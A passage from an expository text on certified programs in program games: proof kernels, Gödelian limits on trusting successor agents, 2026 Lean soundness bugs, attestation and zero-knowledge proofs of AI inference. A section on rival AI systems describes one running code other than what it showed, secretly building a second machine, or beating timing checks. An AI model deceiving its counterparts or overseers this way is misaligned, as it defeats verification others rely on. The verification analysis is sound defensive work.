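The economist Karl Wärneryd (2009) proved a related limit in the workshop paper *Observable Strategies*. If each decision rule specifies a move against every decision rule the opponent might have, players cannot have all possible decision rules available and also observe each other's rules completely before a game.

With two moves and two decision rules to respond to, there are four ways of responding, and so four decision rules. There are 16 ways of responding to those four, and so on. No set is large enough to contain every way of responding to its own members. For any set, we can define a new rule that makes the opposite of the move the opponent's rule would make against itself. The new rule responds to each rule in the set differently from how that rule responds to itself, so it can't be in the set.

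Program games avoid the contradiction by allowing only decision rules that someone can write as programs. A programmer can still write "run the opponent's program on its own text and make the opposite move". But when this program receives its own text, it keeps running copies of itself and never makes a move. The contradiction would return if every program always made a move.

Wärneryd's solution is to restrict what players observe. Each player learns only which of several classes the opponent's decision rule belongs to, and may respond to the classes in any way. In one of his examples, the first class contains the decision rules that cooperate with members of that class, and the second contains all others. Two players who cooperate with the first class and defect against the second are in equilibrium. The one-bit proctor provides exactly this information, because its bit shows whether a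 program cooperates with certified opponents. Wärneryd notes that his solution would fail if players reported their own class, since they would have a reason to lie. With a certificate, the other player has something to check and doesn't have to rely on such a report.

In a later version, *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, Wärneryd (2014) describes this approach as considerably simpler than earlier ones with similar results. Peters and Szentes (2012) take one of those earlier approaches in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, which studies contracts that depend on other players' contracts. When players have no private information, these contracts support a wide range of outcomes, as program equilibria do, but with private information they support fewer outcomes than a central designer could achieve.

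Each contract is a formula in the language of arithmetic that determines which actions its owner may take, given numbers that encode the other players' contracts. In a 2009 version of the paper, Peters and Szentes explain that they preferred formulas to programs because a program may never stop, and they found it arbitrary to allow only programs that always stop. A formula is either true or false, so every combination of contracts has a definite outcome.

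The parties may be unable to work out that outcome, though. "Cooperate if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and defect otherwise" is a valid contract of this kind, but nobody yet knows what it requires. The contracts that Peters and Szentes use to support their equilibria are computable, so parties can avoid the problem by using only those contracts.

Their language also avoids Wärneryd's contradiction, because it can't express the contract that always makes the opposite move. That contract would need a formula that separates the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. Tarski's theorem also conflicts with the 2009 version's claim that a contract can cooperate with every contract equivalent to a given one, however it is worded. For any arithmetical statement, a party could write a contract that is equivalent to the given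 one exactly when the statement is true, so recognising every equivalent contract would require recognising every true statement of arithmetic.

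## Who checks the proctor?

A proctor is itself a program, and it protects the parties only if it is sound. It relies on axioms somebody chose and a computer somebody built, so each party has to decide how much of this to trust.

### What a certificate depends on

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a certified program to follow its rule. For the program that shares out 100 units, it includes these parts:

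| Part | What a fault could do |
|---|---|
| Axioms and inference rules | If they lead to a contradiction, every statement has a proof, including "total never exceeds 100" for a program that hands out 130 |
| Checker | It may accept a step that the inference rules forbid |
| Model of the programming language | It may treat numbers as unlimited when the processor's numbers wrap around |
| Compiler | It may turn a compliant program into machine code that breaks the rule |
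| Hardware | It may run the checker or the certified program incorrectly |

The prover is missing from the table because the checker catches its mistakes. Suppliers can sometimes remove other parts too. Necula and Lee proved that the machine code of their packet filters was safe, so nobody had to trust a compiler, as they would if only the source code were certified. *Trust*, a guide for users of the proof assistant Lean, describes two translations involved in running a Lean program, from Lean to C and from C to machine code. Some Lean functions also have hand-written replacements, which must behave exactly like the originals.

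The parties must also have written down the rule they meant, which no check of the proof can confirm.

### Small kernels

Designers keep the checker small by sending every proof through one short program, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). The idea comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. In LCF, a theorem is a protected kind of data, and only the functions that implement the axioms and inference rules can create one.

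For the even numbers, one function would return the theorem "0 is even", and another would turn "*n* is even" into "*n* + 2 is even". A search procedure might be thousands of lines long and full of mistakes, but it would have to call the second function three times to obtain "6 is even", and no series of calls would produce "3 is even".

Lean and Coq use a related design, in which the search procedure writes the whole proof and the kernel then checks it. A proctor needs either this design or an LCF system that records its steps, because other parties can recheck only saved proofs.

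Kernels vary widely in size. HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, has a kernel of about 400 lines, according to *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006). Lean's has several thousand lines and Coq's well over ten thousand, because their logics have more features and their designers wanted faster checking. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers, and the changes introduced some soundness bugs.

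### What a proctor can't prove about itself

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the proctor cannot certify its own soundness. The theorem follows quickly from Löb's theorem. If Peano Arithmetic (PA) could prove "0 = 1 has no proof", it could also prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", because it would have proved the condition false. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

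Suppose a proctor accepts proofs in PA, the rule is "never output D", and the program is "output D". PA can prove that this program breaks the rule. If PA could also prove the proctor sound, it could prove that the program has no certificate, and so that PA leaves at least one statement unproved. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do. PA therefore cannot prove that the proctor will never certify "output D".

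PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that the proctor is sound for this rule. Suppose PA proved that a program never outputs D, but the program output D at step 1,000. Those 1,000 steps could be written out as a PA proof that the program does output D, so PA would be inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a proctor is right about a rule such as "answers every input". By Gödel's theorem, PA stays consistent when the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added. The resulting system proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually ends, although the search never ends. To prove a proctor sound for such rules, the stronger system needs an axiom that PA's conclusions about them are true. That system still can't prove its own consistency.

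A proctor's inability to prove its own soundness doesn't make ordinary certificates more doubtful. Such a proof would give us little reason to trust the proctor anyway, since an inconsistent system could also produce one. The certificate for the 100-unit program uses elementary arithmetic and induction over requests. Anyone who rejects the axioms behind these has to reject most of mathematics, and a false certificate is much more likely to come from a bug in the checker than from a flaw in those axioms.

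### Approving a successor

The theorem does matter when a certified agent has to approve a rewritten version of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can do the same in turn. They called this "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

Suppose an agent acts only after finding a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that works in the same way but faster. It could reason as follows:

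1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The successor is therefore safe if every action that T proves safe really is safe.
3. T can't prove this. Some actions are plainly unsafe, so T would be proving that it has no proof of their safety, and hence that it is consistent.

The agent has to reject the successor, even though they share the same axioms and caution. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one beforehand, because a faster successor is useful mainly for finding actions that the agent hasn't thought of. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this inability to trust later agents' conclusions the "Löbian obstacle".

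An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T with the added axiom that T is sound, T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> with the added axiom that T<sub>1</sub> is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve one that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>. Each replacement loses an axiom, so after 100 replacements the agent uses only T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

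A separate proctor avoids the decline. If the proctor uses T<sub>1</sub> and every agent uses T, the proctor can prove that any agent that acts only on proofs in T is safe. That proof covers every successor, because no agent has to approve another. The problem returns only when the proctor has to approve its own replacement.

For some rules, the successor's design can make trust in T unnecessary. If the successor's outputs pass through a filter, as the grants do in the 100-unit program, T only has to prove that the filter works. This only works for rules that a program can check directly before it acts, and "safe" is usually not such a rule.

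The parties could also limit the length of the successor's proofs. For any particular limit, T can prove that the conclusions it reaches by proofs within that limit are true. But that proof gets longer as the limit rises, so an agent with a length limit may be unable to approve a successor with the same limit.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, because such an agent can consider it very likely that T's conclusions are true without proving that they are. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that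 looked best before it made its observations. This approach may suit an agent that wants to improve itself, but it is less useful to a suspicious partner, who can recheck a proof line by line but may not share the agent's probabilities.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Checkers have failed in practice, and researchers found several bugs in Lean during 2026, some with the help of AI. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has settled, states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

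The disproof exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures in terms of themselves. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The developers pushed a fix one hour after his report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda.

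Another bug involved hashes, short numbers that a program computes from expressions to compare them quickly. Two different expressions occasionally have the same hash. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an invalid proof that used such collisions to make the kernel treat different expressions as equal. Several official versions, including 4.28.0 and 4.33.0, accepted the proof. Checkers that independently worked out the relevant definition rejected it.

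A false proof can also be accepted when the kernel has no fault. Lean's native evaluation shortcut lets the kernel accept the result of a compiled calculation without repeating it, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short false proof that Lean accepted because of an error in a function that extracts part of a text. A proctor can avoid this risk by refusing certificates that use native evaluation.

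Other proof assistants have similar problems. Coq, now called Rocq, has a command that lists the assumptions behind a proof. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, the command sometimes misses an unsafe assumption, and so reports no unexpected assumptions behind a proof of a false statement. Coq's separate checker rejects the file containing that proof.

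### Checking a proof twice

An honest supplier is unlikely to trigger such bugs, since doing so usually takes a deliberately strange proof. But parties who use a proctor have something to gain from a false certificate, so they need protection against deliberate attacks. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes honest from malicious proofs, and counts unreviewed proofs by AI as potentially malicious.

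For high-risk cases, the reference recommends a tool called comparator. The user first writes the statement to be proved in a file that the proof's supplier can't change. Comparator builds the supplier's proof in an isolated environment, exports it as data and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. It then checks the proof with Lean's kernel and, optionally, a second checker called Nanoda. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the isolation, the operating system and the hardware. The statement must also express what the user meant, and there must be no way to fool all the checkers at once.

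With two checkers, a cheater needs a certificate that gets past both. Kumar's disproof did, but he needed a bug in each. A second checker helps less if it is based on the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, closely follows the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

More independent checkers are becoming available. Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on the same 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Eleven, including the official checker, judged every proof correctly. The official checker took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest of the eleven took 63 seconds. Running several checkers is therefore practical, though even a checker with a perfect score may have bugs that the tests miss.

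Parties can also keep their certificates and recheck them after somebody fixes a bug. This helps in a long relationship, but it comes too late in a single game.

### Proving the checker correct

Researchers have also verified checkers themselves. Gödel's theorem allows a proof that a checker's code follows the inference rules, because it only rules out proving, within the same system, that those rules never lead to a contradiction.

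Harrison's work on HOL Light shows both the limit and a way around it. He used the system to prove that a weaker version of its logic, without the axiom that infinite sets exist, is consistent. After adding an axiom about a larger collection of sets, he proved the full logic consistent too. Candle, a later checker for the same logic, has a soundness proof that extends to the machine code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* mentions that Kumar, who found the Collatz bug, helped write Candle.

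In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau and colleagues (2020) verified a checker for most of Coq's logic. They had to assume that every calculation in the logic ends, which Coq cannot prove about itself because it would imply that the logic is consistent. Their practical reason for the work was that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq.

Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, 20% to 50% slower than the official checker, but the proof that it follows Lean's rules is unfinished. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* lists nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, among the parts still missing. While working on the proof, Carneiro also found an error in his own earlier, handwritten proof about Lean's logic. He now presents some of its theorems as conjectures, but the argument for soundness still holds because it can be made without them.

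### Verified compilers

Even with a perfect checker, a certificate about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof in Coq that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Parties who use it can trust Coq's kernel and the formal definitions of the two languages instead of most of the compiler.

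Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* using Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

Testing with Csmith found wrong-code errors in CompCert only in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the front end. The testing also showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that did not exist on the real machine, although the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. In early 2011, after about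 six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the development version. It had found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's verified ones.

### Certificates from another formal system

The parties may use different formal systems. Suppose Row uses PA and Column uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so Column can accept Row's certificates. Row has no such proof about ZFC, but it can ask for a certificate in PA. Column's supplier can often provide one, because proofs about most programs need only elementary arithmetic.

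Row also doesn't need to believe that ZFC's axioms are true. A certificate for a rule such as "never output D" is correct as long as the system behind it is consistent and can follow a program's steps. For example, ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so one party could add it to ZFC and another could add its negation. Their axioms would contradict each other, but if ZFC is consistent, so are both systems, and each party can accept the other's certificates for this rule.

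Carneiro's earlier work similarly connects Lean to set theory by proving that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when certain axioms about very large sets are added. A party who accepts that assumption has reason to accept Lean certificates for "never" rules, although the proof was for Lean 3 and does not apply directly to Lean 4.

Two parties can't each have a proof in their own system that the other's system is sound. Suppose system A proves that B is sound, and B proves that A is consistent. Since B's proof can be checked in A, and A proves that B is sound, A also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, A is then inconsistent. At least one party must therefore take the other's system on trust, unless they agree to accept only certificates written in a weaker system that both already trust. Suppliers would then have to translate their proofs into that system, but nobody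 would have to trust the translator, because each party could check the result with its own checker.

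## Is the certified program the one that runs, and can it stay secret?

A party can get a certificate for one program and run another. In the one-bit game, Row could submit a conditional program, collect its certificate, and then connect a program that always defects. Column's program would receive a 1 and cooperate, and Row would get 3. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only the text of the submitted program, which doesn't show which program a machine is running.

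People may replace a certified program with an uncertified one without bad intentions. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before polling places may use it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) report in *Accountable Algorithms* that uncertified updates have often replaced the certified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's fingerprint. The hashes in Lean's kernel sometimes coincided, but designers of cryptographic hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The proctor can publish the fingerprint of each program it certifies. Anyone who later obtains a copy can then compute its fingerprint and check whether it matches the certified text exactly, without having to trust whoever supplied the copy.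 They do have to trust the hash function.

The owner still decides which file to run. A fingerprint therefore helps most when somebody, such as a court, can inspect the machine.

### The proctor's own arena

The owners can also hand their programs to the proctor, which runs the certified texts on its own machine and passes on their moves. Row then can't swap programs, but the parties have to trust the arena's operator to run the programs faithfully and keep them secret. This also loses some of the proctor's appeal, because anyone can recheck a certificate but outsiders can't see what happened on the operator's machine. If the programs don't randomise and their owners publish them afterwards, others can rerun them to check the moves.

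The moves that the programs output also have to be carried out. In Tennenholtz's example, cooperating means opening one's disk space to another programmer. A program in the arena might output C while its owner keeps the disk closed. An arena works best when it controls what is at stake, as an exchange does when it holds both traders' deposits.

### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the owner keeps the program on its own machine. A processor built for this purpose contains a secret signing key that its manufacturer vouches for. The processor loads the program into memory that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, computes the program's fingerprint, and signs a report containing the fingerprint and a fresh random number from the other party. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the certified one. The random number prevents the owner from reusing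 an old report.

A valid attestation report establishes that a genuine processor loaded the certified program, but not that the owner acts on the program's output. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels, such as variations in timing that reveal what it is computing.

The party under suspicion usually has the machine in its own building, so it can attack the hardware directly. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the declared protection of the H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have broken attestation on several makers' processors and in some cases recovered signing keys, which would let an attacker sign a report about any program. Manufacturers can fix some flaws and revoke keys,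 but this doesn't help a party that has already relied on a false report in a single game.

### A secret rule for every applicant

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular program without revealing the program. Suppose an office awards grants by a scoring rule that it keeps secret, so that nobody can tailor an application to it. An applicant wants to know that the office didn't adjust the rule to exclude her. Kroll and colleagues call the property she wants procedural regularity. It involves four assurances:

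- The office used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who the applicants were.
- Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the applicant's data.
- No interested party controlled any random choices.

Publishing the rule would not provide all of these, because applicants would still have to trust that the office used it in their own cases.

Suppose the rule is

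score = 3 × years of experience + 2 × test mark.

Before applications open, the office publishes a commitment to the weights 3 and 2, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the office from changing them. A plain fingerprint would not hide the weights. If each is a whole number from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 possible rules, and an applicant could compute the fingerprint of each until one matched. The office therefore includes a long random number, the opening key, in the calculation. To open the commitment, the office reveals the weights and the key, and anyone can check that they produce the published value.

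If the office only publishes a commitment, it could have committed to nonsense, and it can't show otherwise without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues therefore add a zero-knowledge proof. The office commits to its rule, the applicant's data and the decision, and proves that applying the rule to the data gives the decision.

In a simple version, the applicant knows her data and her score, and only the weights are secret. She has 4 years of experience and a test mark of 9, and the office tells her she scored 30. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101, though a real system would use a much larger number. The office uses commitments that anyone can add without opening them, so a sealed 3 and a sealed 50 give a sealed 53.

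1. The office picks two random numbers, say 50 and 77, as masks, and sends the applicant commitments to them. It also applies them to her data as if they were weights. The result is 50 × 4 + 77 × 9 = 893, which leaves 85, and the office tells her this number.
2. She adds the sealed masks to the sealed weights. This gives her sealed versions of the masked weights, 53 and 79, which she can't yet see.
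3. She tosses a coin. On heads, the office opens the masks, and she checks that they give 85. On tails, it opens the masked weights. She checks that 53 × 4 + 79 × 9 = 923, which leaves 14, and that 85 + 30 = 115 also leaves 14.

The two masks are random numbers on their own, and so are the two masked weights. She never sees both pairs in the same round, so she can't subtract the masks from the masked weights to find the weights.

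If the office falsely reports a score of 25, it can't pass both the heads and tails checks. If it announces 85, it fails on tails, because 85 + 25 leaves 9 instead of 14. If it announces 90, it passes on tails but fails on heads. If an office could pass both checks, it could subtract the masks from the masked weights and obtain sealed weights that give the reported score, so the report would be true. Each round therefore catches a false score with probability one half, and after 20 rounds with fresh masks, a false score goes undetected about one time in a million.

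The office can produce a proof that others can check later by replacing the coin tosses with digits from a hash of its messages. But it could then try different messages in private until the digits let it cheat undetected, so such proofs need many more rounds or a method that is more likely to catch cheating in each round.

Every applicant uses the same published commitment, so the proofs show that one rule, fixed in advance, produced all the scores. Applicants have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proofs, but not the office. The scores can still reveal the rule. If another applicant with 5 years of experience and a mark of 6 scored 27, the two applicants could solve two equations for the two weights. The office could announce only who passed, but that would need a more complicated proof, and many such decisions would still reveal something about the rule.

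If the office breaks ties by random draw, it could also repeat the draw until its favourite won. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all random choices from one recorded number, to which the office, the applicant and an outside source each contribute. They mention a US lottery association employee convicted of installing software on the system that drew the numbers and using it to buy winning tickets.

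### A certificate for a secret program

The office's proof shows that a score came from the committed rule. A proctor would also want to certify properties of the rule itself, such as that more experience never lowers a score. Kroll and colleagues note that zero-knowledge techniques apply to any code, including code that analyses other code. The office can therefore run a proof checker on an ordinary certificate and prove, in zero knowledge, that the checker accepted it for the committed program. Everyone else, including the proctor, can then learn that the program complies without seeing the program or the certificate.

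Neither proof shows that the scoring rule is fair. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

### Proofs about neural networks

The company behind an AI model can use the same method by committing to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attaching a proof to each reply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears technically feasible with current methods. An auditor could then check that the model the public uses is the one that outside evaluators tested.

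The largest model with a complete proof appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, the system that produced the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* concerns the larger DeepSeek-V3, but its 2025 evaluation covered only some of that model's components. The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and with the system Solberg presents in *Sable* (2026).

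| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

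FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single graphics processor. Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. Proving still takes much more computing time than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much processor time as an ordinary server, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own server. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

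Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and the results can change with the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company therefore has to serve users the whole-number version, or its proofs will be about a different program from the one that produces the replies.

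The systems also differ in how much of a reply they cover. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, doesn't check random choices, and accepts a reply that was cut short as if it were complete. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the reply ends. But it leaks information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

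Song proposes to check the server's actual rounded-decimal computation. The server records its work, and the proof covers randomly chosen parts of it, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction *f* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When half the work is wrong, 105 checks miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. This would expose a company that secretly used a cheaper model throughout. But if a single token in a 1,000-token reply is wrong, 105 checks miss it about nine times in ten. That is too weak for a proctor, because a single token may turn C into D.

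Song also observes that such a proof shows that the company has a valid record of the computation, not which machine performed it. This is enough if the parties accept only moves that come with a proof, since no other program can then produce a move that counts. But the proof gives no information about other programs the company may be running. Knowing which network produced an output also does not establish that the network follows any particular rule.

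### Disclosing information only to cooperators

A party may keep its program secret to protect trade secrets or other people's data, or because an opponent who read it could exploit its weaknesses. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the last reason with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to split a territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

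Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.1. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it does best to offer 0.1. A strong country 2 then refuses, and the two countries fight. Country 1 expects 0.1 from the war, so both would have been better off if country 1 had kept 0.2 and given up 0.8.

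Country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But they would also discover a weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Country 1 wouldn't risk an attack without knowing where the weak point was, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So if country 2 is strong, it keeps the inspectors out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that chooses their moves and whether to disclose their private information, depending on the other players' devices. Country 2 can submit a device that reveals the country's strength and weak point only if country 1's device will accept the agreed split and not attack. Otherwise, country 2's device keeps the information secret and punishes country 1.

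With such devices, an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player, whatever their private information, at least what they could get if the others kept their own information secret while punishing them. This includes every outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Peters and Szentes's contracts support fewer outcomes because they disclose information unconditionally, so players who try to punish someone can be exploited.

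These devices recognise one another by identity, so, like MIRROR, they may fail to cooperate with other devices that behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build on Oesterheld's simulating programs to construct programs for the same purpose, and a player can gain at most a small amount by deviating from them.

Their model assumes that players can withhold information but can't falsify it. A zero-knowledge proof could ensure this for a program, and could reveal one property while hiding a weakness. It can't do the same for an army, because somebody has to vouch for the figures that go into the proof.

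### Would rival AI systems believe each other's code?

Critics doubt that rival advanced AI systems could cooperate by showing each other their source code. Each could show a harmless program while running another, and revealing its real code would expose its weaknesses. There might also be no manufacturer or operator that both systems trust.

Systems could keep their own code secret by each writing a small representative program, simple enough to certify, and sending it to an arena that reveals only the outcome of the negotiation. This works even if the systems are too complicated for anyone to understand. But a system could send an honest representative, collect what the other side conceded, and break the agreement later. To prevent this, the representatives would need real control over the resources they were dividing.

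In a related proposal, the rivals build a joint successor where both can watch, and let it act for them both. Critics answer that either rival could secretly build a second machine that serves only its builder.

Others reply that a system can investigate which program its rival runs as it would any other fact, for example by inspecting the hardware or comparing the rival's behaviour with the code. The system doesn't need to be certain. With Howard's payoffs, suppose Column thinks that Row is running its certified conditional program with probability *b*, and an always-defecting program otherwise. Column gets 2*b* on average if it complies and 1 if it defects, so it should comply when *b* is more than one half. However, *b* depends on how easily Row can cheat, and if Row can swap programs without detection, Column should expect it to do so.

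Column could try to detect a swap by timing Row's answers. It might send a program that takes 10 seconds on Row's processor but would take 20 in a simulation, and reject any late answer. Column could also examine Row's logs. These might show that the certified program ran, but not that nothing else did, so Column might demand enough difficult calculations to use up Row's spare computing power. These checks require Column to know exactly what hardware Row has. If Row has a faster processor that Column doesn't know about, Row can run the simulation in time.

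## What can be proved about a trained AI system?

Zero-knowledge proofs can establish which neural network produced an output. A wary partner also needs to know how that network will behave, which is much harder to prove than for the programs in the earlier examples. Whoever wrote the 100-unit program knew why its total would stop at 100, and the certificate is based on that reasoning. A network's developers specify a large number of simple arithmetic operations but not the decision rule, which comes from a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights until the outputs fit many examples. The rule depends on all the weights together, and a single weight seldom means anything on its own.

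The individual operations in a neural network are easy to reason about. Many networks do little more than multiply numbers by weights, add up the results and replace negative sums with 0, one layer after another. One pass through the layers always ends, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Proofs are difficult because each of thousands or millions of sums can be either kept or replaced with 0, and a proof has to cover every combination that some input can produce.

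### Bounding the output of a small network

The following network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

```
y = max(0, 2a - b)
z = y - 2a
```

The rule is that *z* never exceeds 1. The simplest way to look for a proof is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since 2*a* lies between 0 and 2, and *b* between 0 and 1, 2*a* − *b* lies between −1 and 2. So *y* lies between 0 and 2. The method then gives *z* a range of 0 − 2 = −2 to 2 − 0 = 2, which is too wide to prove the rule.

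The rule is true, though. If 2*a* is at least *b*, then *y* is 2*a* − *b* and *z* is −*b*. If 2*a* is less than *b*, then *y* is 0 and *z* is −2*a*, which is greater than −1 because *b* is at most 1. In both cases *z* lies between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats *y* and 2*a* as unrelated. To get *z* = 2, *a* would have to be 1 in the first line and 0 in the second. The Linux kernel's analysis rejected the safe eBPF program for the same reason.

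Verification tools use several refinements to recover the lost connection:

| Method | Bounds on *z* |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2 to 2 |
| Interval arithmetic, with *a* split at 0.5 | −2 to 1 |
| Zonotope | −4/3 to 2/3 |
| Linear bounds | −1 to 2/3 |
| Mixed-integer programming | −1 to 0 |

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here, one split at *a* = 0.5 is enough to prove the rule. If *a* is at most 0.5, then *y* is at most 1 and 2*a* is at least 0, so *z* is at most 1. If *a* is at least 0.5, then *y* is at most 2 and 2*a* is at least 1, so *z* is again at most 1.

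Linear bound propagation keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. When *x* runs from −1 to 2, max(0, *x*) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, which is 2/3 × (*x* + 1). With 2*a* − *b* in place of *x*, this gives

*z* ≤ 2/3 × (2*a* − *b* + 1) − 2*a* = 2/3 − 2/3 *a* − 2/3 *b*,

which is at most 2/3. For the lower bound, any line through 0 with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below max(0, *x*). A slope of 0 gives *z* ≥ −2*a*, which can be as low as −2, while a slope of 1 gives *z* ≥ −*b*, which is at least −1. Good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

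A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so contributions from the same input can cancel. Mixed-integer programming gives each max operation a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which input is larger, and a solver then finds the exact range. But a network with 300 such operations has 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Tools therefore use bounds that take little computation where they suffice, and split only the remaining cases. For example, if the rule were "*z* never exceeds 0.5", the linear bound of 2/3 would be too loose to prove it, but splitting on whether 2*a* is at least *b* would settle whether the rule holds.

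The two cases, *a* above 0.5 and *a* below 0.5, form a certificate that anyone can recheck by hand. A certificate for a large network may have to list an enormous number of cases.

### What verification tools achieve

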